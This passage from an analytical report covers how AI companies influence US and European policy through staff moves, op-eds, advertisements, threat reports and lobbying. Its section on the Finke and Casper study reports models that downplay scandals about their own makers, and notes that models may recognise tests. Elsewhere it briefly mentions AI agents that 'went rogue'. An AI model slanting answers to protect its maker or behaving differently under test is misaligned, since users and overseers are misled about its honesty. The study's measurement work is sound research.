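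Under Trump, more people came straight from companies and investment firms, and Sacks kept a large stake in the industry while he advised on it. He was a "special government employee", a part-time post limited to 130 days a year. Weiss (2025) reported in *Fortune* that he and Craft Ventures first sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own. He also sold his shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI. On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel waived his conflicts of interest over general rules for "the digital asset industry", in a memo obtained by The Lever. A later waiver covered AI.

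The two sides measure Sacks's remaining stake differently. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites the first waiver's estimate that his private shares in crypto-related companies made up less than 3.8% of his investments. But according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025), he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. That count probably overstates their AI holdings, since almost every software company now claims to use AI. The report also quoted the ethics scholar Kathleen Clark, who called the documents "sham ethics waivers". Sacks's spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that the job had cost him money.

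Senator Warren's office (2025) asked whether he had exceeded his 130 days. After he resigned, he stayed on as co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*. He reportedly helped delay an executive order on AI in 2026. Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang also joined the council, and Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes them as influential in shaping policy.

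Helberg's case comes closest to a supplier influencing policy through an adviser who helps define the threat. He advised Palantir's chief executive while sitting on the congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. But the commission had eleven other members, and Sacks, who had ties to some of the same investors, later described the race with China in terms of market share.

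A president also picks advisers who already agree with him. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, five months before Trump named Sacks. The advisers therefore probably had little influence on the turn against regulation. They may have had more influence on the decision to sell powerful chips to China, which was not in the platform and which Sacks and Huang both favoured.

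### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Each was to serve about 120 hours a year and advise on how soldiers could use commercial technology. The Army said they would stay out of matters involving their own companies.

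Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI. Such contracts take months to arrange, so the timing is weak evidence that the posts helped OpenAI win it. In July the Pentagon gave contracts of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI, none of which had an executive in the unit. The posts are more likely to matter because military leaders get to know the executives. A general who has worked with a Palantir executive as a fellow officer may listen to him differently the next time the executive describes a threat.

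### Cédric O and Mistral

Europe's best-known case is that of Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs from 2019 to 2022, who later became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a Paris AI developer founded in 2023. Birhane and colleagues list his move as an example of the revolving door. The French press reported that he had paid €176 for shares worth about €23 million on paper by the end of 2023.

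As a minister, O had supported strict European rules for the largest online platforms. In June 2023 he helped organise a letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the EU's planned AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. In this version of the AI race, the danger was dependence on American companies. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The final act kept binding rules, but its exemption for openly released models suited Mistral.

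O's role in this is uncertain. The French ethics authority had restricted his lobbying of former government colleagues, and President Macron wanted a French AI champion in any case. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, to protect. In February 2024, after negotiators agreed on the act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed some European legislators, who had heard that lighter rules would help Europe depend less on American firms.

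### What research on the revolving door has measured

The best evidence that connections have a price comes from lobbying in general. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied former congressional staff who had become lobbyists, and measured what happened to their fees when the senator they once worked for left office. In simplified form, they estimated:

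ln(revenueᵢₜ) = αᵢ + γₜ + β × connectedᵢₜ + errorᵢₜ

αᵢ captures whatever is constant about lobbyist *i*, such as talent, and γₜ captures changes that affect all lobbyists at time *t*. The variable "connected" falls from one to zero when the senator leaves, so β measures what the connection is worth. Revenue fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.27. The drop was sudden and lasting, but a lobbyist still knows how the Senate works after a senator leaves, so clients must have been paying partly for access.

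Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) similarly found in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* that when legislators moved to a committee on a different subject, the lobbyists connected to them tended to change subject too.

These studies show that clients pay for access, but not that the access changed a vote or an official's view of a threat. They also concern congressional staff who became lobbyists, whereas Sacks and Krishnan moved from industry into government. The studies do help explain Anthropic's hiring of Chhabra and Kelly, which came after Biden had left office, when their connections to the White House had lost most of their immediate value. The company was therefore probably paying for their expertise or hiring people who shared its outlook, though it may also have been betting on a later Democratic administration.

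Evidence is mixed on whether the hope of a future job makes officials more lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined law firms defending clients against it had generally been tougher enforcers, possibly to show off their skills. Favouritism can be measured among patent examiners because each makes many similar decisions. It would be hard to detect in the same way among AI officials, who make a few large decisions, usually with many other people.

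### The case for hiring from industry

Government lacks technical staff. Stanford's AI Index reported that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in North America went into government in 2021, against about 65% who went into industry. Schmidt and Work called this shortage the greatest single obstacle to the government's use of AI for national security.

People draw opposite conclusions from the government's shortage of AI expertise. In May 2023 Schmidt argued that officials knew too little to regulate AI and should leave it to the industry (Hetzner, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*). Two years earlier he had signed a report that proposed a national academy to train digital specialists for government and warned against just adding a few posts for Silicon Valley technologists. But an academy would take years to produce experienced staff, and until then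 most people who understand frontier models will have learnt about them inside a company.

The UK AI Security Institute, whose tests supported OpenAI's warning about its models' hacking ability, recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. Irving had also worked at OpenAI, and his experience made him better able to check AI companies' claims about their models. A civil service that barred people like him would have had to rely more on those claims. The institute's staff can also return to industry, and the better they are at testing models, the more an AI company will offer them.

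## How do op-eds, essays, advertisements and company reports carry the message?

AI companies also make their case in public. Executives write for opinion pages, companies buy advertisements, and their investigators publish findings that politicians quote. These channels differ in whom they reach and how much the audience learns about who is speaking.

### Op-eds and essays

An op-ed is a short opinion article by someone outside a newspaper's staff. Editors choose which ones to print and add a line about the writer's job, but that line seldom mentions what the writer's employer wants from government. Op-eds in national newspapers are useful to companies largely because legislators, their staff and journalists read them.

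In July 2024 Sam Altman published an op-ed in *The Washington Post* called "Who will control the future of AI?". He wrote that there were only two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI, and in the other, authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power. He asked for better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. Readers knew that he ran OpenAI, but they would have had to work out that the company needed the data centres. Eight months later, OpenAI asked the White House for much the same infrastructure.

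Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger published an op-ed on chip controls in *The Wall Street Journal* two weeks before Trump took office in January 2025. The incoming administration therefore heard the argument from Pottinger, a former Trump official, as well as from Amodei, the head of a company that stood to gain.

Essays that writers publish on their own websites have no editor and no length limit. They reach fewer people at first, but those people tend to work in technology or AI policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024, ran to 165 pages and argued that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Soon afterwards, as Transformer reported, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP. The fund came to manage more than $1.5 billion and mainly buys shares in energy, chip and data centre companies, which would benefit from the trillion-dollar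 building programme the essay proposed.

The fund is evidence that Aschenbrenner believes his forecast, since he has bet his career and his clients' money on it. It also gives him a reason to keep persuading others. But its success would not show that he was right about China, because chipmakers and power companies would profit from an AI boom even if Beijing had no interest in an AI race.

Investors write such essays too. Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay opposing AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". His firm used the same argument against SB 1047.

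In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI in which he called for transparency laws and chip controls. He also wrote that AI companies might misuse their power. Such an admission ought to count for more than a warning about a rival, but it carried little risk for him because he did not accuse Anthropic of anything in particular.

### Advertisements

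Advertisers can choose their audience and don't have to persuade an editor. Some advertisements also look like journalism. In 2017 the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the technological contest with China to the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*.

The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". A QR code led to a letter about China's growing abilities, with a five-point plan for beating it. Wang addressed it to Trump, but everyone else in Washington could see it. He put his name to it, so anyone could look up his company's defence contracts.

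Viewers of the American Edge Project's advertisements cannot tell from the group's name that Meta funds it. Its first advertisement, in August 2020, was an uplifting spot about how technology had kept people connected that year. It did not discuss policy, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*.

By 2024 the group was buying advertisements against AI regulation. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* counted more than 150 on Facebook between February and June, costing $150,000 to $190,000. In them, the group argued that regulation would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake the United States. Some included lines such as "We need 100 letters TODAY". Letters from the public can persuade a legislator who would ignore a lobbyist, even if an advertisement prompted the letters. The figures came from Meta's public archive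 of advertisements.

In May 2025 the group launched "Values", an advertisement for television, streaming and social media. Axios (2025) reported a seven-figure budget, which is at least five times what the group had spent on Facebook in those five months of 2024. The narrator warned that "America can't lose this race to China" and that whichever country led in both open- and closed-source AI would "define the future". The mention of open-source AI suited Meta, which was then releasing its Llama models for anyone to download. In *Why Do We Need AGI?*, Costigan described seeing the advertisement on CNN during a flight. The final shot named the American Edge Project. Costigan knew who was behind it, but most passengers presumably did not.

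### What OpenAI found in June 2026

AI companies also publish threat reports about people who misuse their products. Journalists and officials receive these reports as evidence, which makes the reports more persuasive than advertisements. On 10 June 2026 OpenAI released *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, about two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that it had banned.

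OpenAI called the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators wrote prompts in Chinese and asked for short comments and cartoons in English, in which supposed Americans complained that data centres were raising their electricity bills. They took details from a regional newspaper's coverage of the prices that a grid operator paid for generating capacity. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the results next to links to genuine news stories. One hashtag was #datacentersuccess, although the campaign opposed data centres. OpenAI thought the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company that served provincial governments.

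The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators told ChatGPT to draw Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. OpenAI could not determine who they worked for, but it linked them to other X accounts that had falsely claimed, from late 2025, that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen.

Most of the operations' posts that OpenAI found drew little or no visible engagement. OpenAI rated the operations Category One on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads, meaning they stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond their own accounts. Ben Nimmo, the OpenAI investigator who devised the scale before he joined the company, told reporters that "the debate existed already" (Axios, *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, 2026). This was the first time OpenAI had seen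 a China-linked operation use its models in the argument over data centres.

### How others used the findings

Politicians and campaigners were blaming China for opposition to data centres before OpenAI published anything. In a May report, the Bitcoin Policy Institute pointed to Chinese state media, including an article about rising American electricity bills that *China Daily* had published openly under its own name. The chief executive of the American Edge Project wrote that Beijing was trying to talk Americans into "handcuffing ourselves". In Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, experts called it far-fetched that China was meaningfully driving the backlash.

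*Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) reported that on 4 June Republicans on the House energy committee claimed "strong evidence" of foreign influence. Six days later Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate. His letter (Cotton, 2026) cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute and did not mention OpenAI. He wrote that foreign-funded charities had put more than $2 billion into American advocacy groups, but did not say how much of it went to campaigns against data centres.

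OpenAI's findings gave these people a better source. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, used them to call for sanctions on Chinese contractors, visa restrictions and possibly tighter export controls. It also recommended that Washington give the targeted American companies intelligence and legal help. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, was more restrained. In the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026), he acknowledged that Americans had legitimate questions about data centres and promised to keep investigating.

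Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, went further. The op-ed, which the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published in July, turned the findings against Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had introduced a bill to pause data centre construction. It is a good example of what Entman meant by a frame:

| Part of the op-ed | What Rosen writes | What it does |
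| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | "Pioneering technology companies" face local activists, sceptics and "outright degrowthers" | Judges the two sides before giving any evidence |
| Second paragraph | China is "another extraordinarily influential force" in the debate | Defines the problem |
| OpenAI's findings | A "blockbuster report" uncovered two groups of Chinese accounts | Supports the definition |
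| Other news about China | China has nearly caught up in AI and is smuggling chips | Raises the stakes |
| The bill | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez give China "unwitting assistance" | Names a domestic cause |
| Sanders's panel with two Chinese academics | Sanders's efforts now look "even more reprehensible" | Passes moral judgement |
| Near the end | The Chinese campaign "seems to have had little effect" | Concedes the main weakness |
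| Last paragraph | Some objections to data centres are legitimate, but Americans don't need foreign interference | Implies a remedy, which is to distrust the opposition |

Rosen concedes this nine paragraphs after calling China extraordinarily influential, and the two claims can't both be right. The criticism of Sanders depends on the claim that China is influential. Sanders introduced the bill in March, and Rosen offers no evidence that the senator or his supporters saw the Chinese posts. The bill could also be good even if a bad campaign supports it. Rosen doesn't address whether data centres raise electricity bills, the question that matters most to residents, or mention that OpenAI itself depends on data centres.

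Other writers drew similar conclusions about critics of AI. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* made the accusation in its headline. The Heritage Foundation's *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* urged officials who hear criticism of data centres to keep in mind an alliance between Chinese entities and the far left. Officials who followed this advice would have a reason to discount complaints without checking them.

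Most of the opposition seems to be American. Collins (2026) noted in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* that Republicans led 55% of it. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points since February and March. Masley (2026) reviewed the main reports in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* and concluded that foreign efforts were tiny next to the local backlash. He conceded that groups funded by a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party had helped angry residents block projects in one or two places. Masley favours economic growth and has little sympathy for the backlash, so he had no obvious motive to play down China's role.

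The accusation continued anyway. In late August, X said it had found about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese network, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy. Walker (2026) reported the figures under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, but also wrote that the domestic opposition was "very real" and that X's owner, Elon Musk, needs data centres for his AI business.

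### Accurate and convenient

OpenAI's findings are probably accurate. The company describes specific accounts and posts, admits it is uncertain who ran them, and concludes that the campaigns failed. That conclusion makes the story less alarming, so a company exaggerating the threat would have had little reason to include it. X's later announcement is consistent with the findings but doesn't confirm them, and X had a similar interest. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the most important evidence, the prompts.

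The report was also useful to OpenAI, which had been asking the government for quicker permits and power lines for data centres. It called AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership" and linked it to "the broader democratic AI ecosystem", much as OpenAI's lobbying had. It also compared OpenAI to the rare earth companies that Chinese accounts attacked in 2022, and noted that China's 2021 Five-Year Plan had "securitized" that industry. OpenAI's own language similarly presents data centres as a security matter. OpenAI published the findings under "Global Affairs", the department whose head had signed its 2025 requests to the White House, and promoted them with a livestream.

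OpenAI also chose which operations to write about. Its earlier threat reports usually covered several countries and subjects, while this one covered only China and only debates about American technology policy. Outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI would also have published evidence of fake accounts praising data centres. Even if every detail in a report is true, the selection can give a misleading impression of how much foreign interference matters.

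The Chinese operators had done something similar. They used accurate information, as TechSpot pointed out in the headline of *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026), and deceived people mainly by posing as Americans. Whether data centres raise household bills depends on electricity markets, regardless of who asks.

### Whom journalists quote

Most people see these messages in news stories. Birhane and colleagues cite two studies of which sources reporters quote on AI. Tanner and Bryden (2023) analysed 1,000 articles and found that reporters quoted corporate voices by far the most often, and that none of the 25 most quoted voices came from civil society. Barakat (2024) found that 67% of quotes in *The New York Times* came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. The newspaper tended to describe industry insiders as experts and their critics as sceptics.

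Those counts measure who gets quoted, not whether readers believed them. A reporter covering a product launch has to quote the maker, and a reporter investigating a company should ask for its reply, so even critical coverage can contain many corporate quotes. Both studies also predate the fight over data centres. Residents, mayors and state legislators have become part of that story, so the balance of quotes may well be different.

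Companies and their owners can also influence the news through money. *The Washington Post*, which ran Altman's op-ed and Wang's advertisement, belongs to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, which builds data centres and has invested in Anthropic. OpenAI pays News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, to use its articles, and has funded new local Axios newsrooms. These are conflicts of interest, but they don't show that anyone changed a story. The *Post* also exposed Facebook's role in the American Edge Project.

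### Do AI systems protect their makers?

People increasingly ask chatbots to explain the news. Journalists use them too, and by one 2025 estimate AI wrote at least part of 9% of American newspaper articles. A company could therefore influence what people think of it through its AI, without writing an op-ed or buying an advertisement. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, September 2026) tested whether AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them.

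Finke and Casper collected 206 negative stories about seven companies, mostly from *The New York Times* and Hacker News, a technology forum, and added some that experts suggested. They asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss the stories using 25 different prompts. Some prompts asked whether an article was correct or how it reflected on the company, and others asked what the user should do about it. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its language, content and completeness, with higher scores for answers that were kinder to the company. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and methods before running the test, so they could not choose a more convenient analysis afterwards.

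A simple comparison of averages would have been misleading, because some models are kinder about everyone and some scandals are less serious than others. They therefore estimated each of these effects separately:

score = average + model + story + judge + prompt + θ × own + error

"Own" is +½ when the story is about the model's maker and −½ when it is about another company. θ measures how much more favourably a company's models treat it, after allowing for everything else. A θ of 1 would mean that a model always defended its maker and always condemned other companies, and a θ of 0 would mean no favouritism.

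| Company | θ | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance. xAI's bias is equivalent to about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, and OpenAI's to about 0.15. A single user would probably never notice a bias as small as OpenAI's, but it could still matter across hundreds of millions of conversations.

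The most lopsided answers are easier to spot. Grok 4.3, an xAI model, told the user that "no changes" were needed and praised xAI's transparency when Finke and Casper showed it a blog post about Grok consulting Elon Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. DeepSeek's newest model argued that an accusation by OpenAI did not justify regulating DeepSeek more. Finke and Casper chose these examples because they were extreme, so they are not typical.

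The test cannot show why the bias exists. Companies may have trained it in deliberately, or it may be a side effect, for instance of training on employees' writing. A model may also have developed a tendency to protect its maker without anyone intending it. In its published principles, Anthropic asks its model Claude to be even-handed on political topics but also to be cautious about causing the company reputational harm. Finke and Casper see a tension between those instructions. Claude models did sometimes disclose their conflict of interest.

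In all four companies with a measurable bias, the newest model was the least biased. The problem may be shrinking, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. Two Claude models raised the possibility of a test in at least 23 answers. The result for DeepSeek rests on relatively few stories. Finke and Casper tested how models discuss scandals, so their results don't show whether the same models favour their makers' views on China or regulation. Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers working on political subjects use AI systems from more than one company, or none.

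## Do these narratives change policy?

Officials can hear a company's story and ignore it, or repeat it because they already believed it. To show that a narrative changed a policy, an investigator has to estimate what the government would have done without it:

effect = P(policy with the narrative) − P(policy without it)

Nobody can observe how likely a policy would have been without the narrative. If a president disliked regulation so much that he had a 90 percent chance of rejecting a testing rule anyway, even the most persuasive warning about China could raise that chance by only 10 percentage points, however often he quoted it afterwards.

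Some kinds of evidence help show whether a narrative changed policy. Timing helps if a decision changes within hours of a phone call, though the official may already have been about to change it. Officials' stated reasons are weaker evidence, because politicians pick reasons they can defend in public. Defeats are useful evidence too. If companies invoke China in every fight and lose half of them, invoking China cannot be enough to win. Where companies asked for opposite things, the industry's wishes cannot explain the result, so an investigator has to ask why some companies prevailed.

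### The order Trump called off

The best-documented case is an executive order on frontier models that the White House prepared in the spring of 2026 after a warning from Anthropic. The company had withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, as Binkley and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*. An administration that had promised to undo Joe Biden's AI rules then spent weeks negotiating its own testing scheme, which is hard to explain without Mythos. But officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's word, because the company had shared the model with the government.

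In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) examine a leaked draft. Most of it consisted of instructions for agencies to strengthen the government's own networks. The contested part concerned a voluntary review. The National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The drafters added a clause ruling out any compulsory licence.

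On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing of an AI executive order the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he didn't want anything to get in the way of that lead. He said the order "could have been a blocker", according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

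Accounts differ on who persuaded Trump. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, reportedly phoned him that morning without telling the president's staff and warned that the voluntary review could turn into compulsory licensing, slow American companies and help China. Sacks had earlier indicated that he would not oppose the order, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) quotes Musk as saying that the president spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg. Sacks's call is therefore better supported than the other two.

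Kahn reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for the order, and a person familiar with the matter told Semafor the same about OpenAI. They had little to lose, since both already let government testers examine their models. According to Semafor's sources, the opponents succeeded because they could appeal to officials who already wanted AI to develop faster, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice-president's office.

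There are other explanations. Some of Nextgov's sources said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. That might explain a new date, but not why the text later changed, and Trump gave a different reason. One of Axios's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation", in which case the callers were urging him to do something he already favoured. Departments were also quarrelling over their roles. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the testing of models, and the intelligence agencies wanted that role too. An industry source asked why the Treasury should have a leading role in fixing software flaws.

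### What changed in twelve days

Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called it "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identified two notable differences. The signed order cut the government's maximum period of access to a model from 90 days to 30, and it added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the testing scheme's drafters must consult. In the signed text, published in the *Federal Register* as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Commerce takes part through the director of its standards institute, the parent body of the testing centre CAISI.

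The cut in the review window from 90 days to 30 is the clearest sign of company influence. Technology companies had reportedly pushed for 14 days, so they got most of the cut they wanted. CAISI estimates that the American lead is eight months, so 90 days is more than a third of the lead and 30 days is about an eighth. Both fractions overstate the likely delay, because the review is optional and a company can keep working on a model while the government examines it. The Commerce change fits the dispute between departments better than it fits fear of China.

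The calls probably delayed the order by twelve days, and company objections probably shortened the review. The effect of the race narrative is less clear. Trump had said the review might get in the way of the American lead over China. That lead cannot have grown much between 21 May and 2 June, yet he signed an order that kept the review. The China argument gave him a public reason to postpone signing, and it may have helped to shorten the review.

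It is harder to say why the review was voluntary, since the drafters had decided that before anyone phoned. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that voluntary measures have become the limit of the administration's policy, when they might have been its minimum. Years of company argument may have helped to set that limit, but so did Trump's dislike of regulation, and one week's events are not enough to separate the two influences. Lennett (2026) collected reactions to the order in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that it gave officials new ways to control AI.

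### When company heads asked for a slowdown

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk called on AI companies to slow down after several incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue. Two days later, Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He soon went further, as ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

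Other executives had lobbied in private. The Korean journalist Jeong (2026), in *Huang and Musk Derail Private Oversight Body Led by the AI Big Three*, summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that Jensen Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk had each met Trump in the preceding weeks to object to a proposed oversight body. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested the body, which would have been funded by AI companies and set safety standards for high-risk models, much as an industry-funded regulator supervises American stockbrokers. The objectors feared that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would dominate it. The White House then dropped the idea, although Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had favoured stronger oversight. Musk thus appears to have opposed a body that might have policed the slowdown he had publicly asked for.

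On 29 September Trump announced a voluntary accord with the companies instead. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Tech leaders sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it included internal and external reviews and that Trump called it "morally binding". Zuckerberg said that each company's board would review the auditors' reports. Gold (2026) traced the idea in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* to a conversation involving Zuckerberg, who, according to a single source, had begun thinking about it at a state dinner the week before.

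If the reports are right, a few executives with access to the president stopped one policy and helped design another. Their reported objection was about which companies would have power, and did not depend on China. Trump made the China argument himself, saying on the day of the accord that the race had no "second place". The episode is therefore better evidence that access influences policy than that narratives do. The warning of catastrophe did have some effect, since probably no one would have drafted the accord without it. But Amodei and Altman, who lead two of the most advanced laboratories, had asked for much more than a promise of self-policing.

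### Two California bills

California offers something closer to a controlled comparison. Governor Gavin Newsom received two bills on the most powerful AI models from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main target | Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
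| Main duties | Write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| Enforcement | The state could sue over catastrophic harm | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic | Said after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked California to accept federal or European agreements as compliance |

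Opponents of SB 1047 included Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi. Some of them warned that the bill would help China. Musk supported the bill. Newsom did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier that month he had told a technology conference that the bill might have a chilling effect, particularly on developers who release their models openly.

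The evidence suggests that Newsom was worried about jobs and tax revenue leaving California, a worry that companies had also encouraged. OpenAI had written to Wiener that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The China argument may have moved Newsom most without his saying so, but if he found it persuasive, he had a strong incentive to use it, because it sounds better than protecting local employers.

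By the time SB 53 reached Newsom's desk, the race narrative was much more prominent than it had been for SB 1047. DeepSeek had released R1, Trump had published an AI Action Plan about winning the race, and the American Edge Project was running advertisements against state AI laws. If the narrative decided which bills became law, SB 53 should have had a harder time. It became law because Wiener had dropped the outside audits, the shutdown requirement and the special liability for catastrophes, and kept the parts that made companies disclose what they were doing.

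The industry's opposition therefore appears to have changed the content of California's AI law without preventing its passage. But after the veto, Newsom commissioned the expert report that Fei-Fei Li co-led, which recommended transparency on its merits. Wiener might have followed that advice even if no company had objected to the earlier bill. Newsom had also become one of Trump's leading opponents by 2025, and signing a state AI law let him contrast himself with a president who opposed such laws.

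### The fight over state laws

Congress could preempt such state laws, meaning that federal law would override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban argued that the country could not beat China with fifty sets of rules, and several large technology companies backed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

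The vote was a clear defeat for the industry, though the margin exaggerates it. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium on state AI laws, voted to remove it after his compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Some of the opposition came from Republicans with concerns that the China argument did not address, and that could matter more to them even if they believed it. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and musicians in Tennessee, whose voices AI can imitate. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their powers.

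The companies' allies failed again that autumn, when Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order declaring that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that state regulation stood in the way of winning it. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, 2026). A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order mostly created pressure. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department then joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, and in June 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress circulated a draft law that would set up a federal system and temporarily suspend certain state laws.

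States kept legislating. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He campaigned for the state Senate against the industry's political money, and *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) reported in June that he had won. By August Trump was still asking Congress to override "cumbersome" state laws (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

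OpenAI cited China when it asked the White House for protection from state laws in 2025, but by May 2026 Semafor was reporting that the company was promoting state-level regulation with the White House's approval. OpenAI may have preferred to help write state laws once a federal law looked unlikely. If so, it had used the China argument to support one way of getting lighter or more uniform rules, and could drop the argument when another way became available.

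Preemption is therefore the best evidence that the race narrative has limits. The narrative appears in a presidential order, so Trump either accepted it or found it useful. But it did not persuade the Senate to support preemption, even though Republicans controlled the chamber and members of both parties had talked about beating China only weeks earlier.

### Competitiveness in Europe

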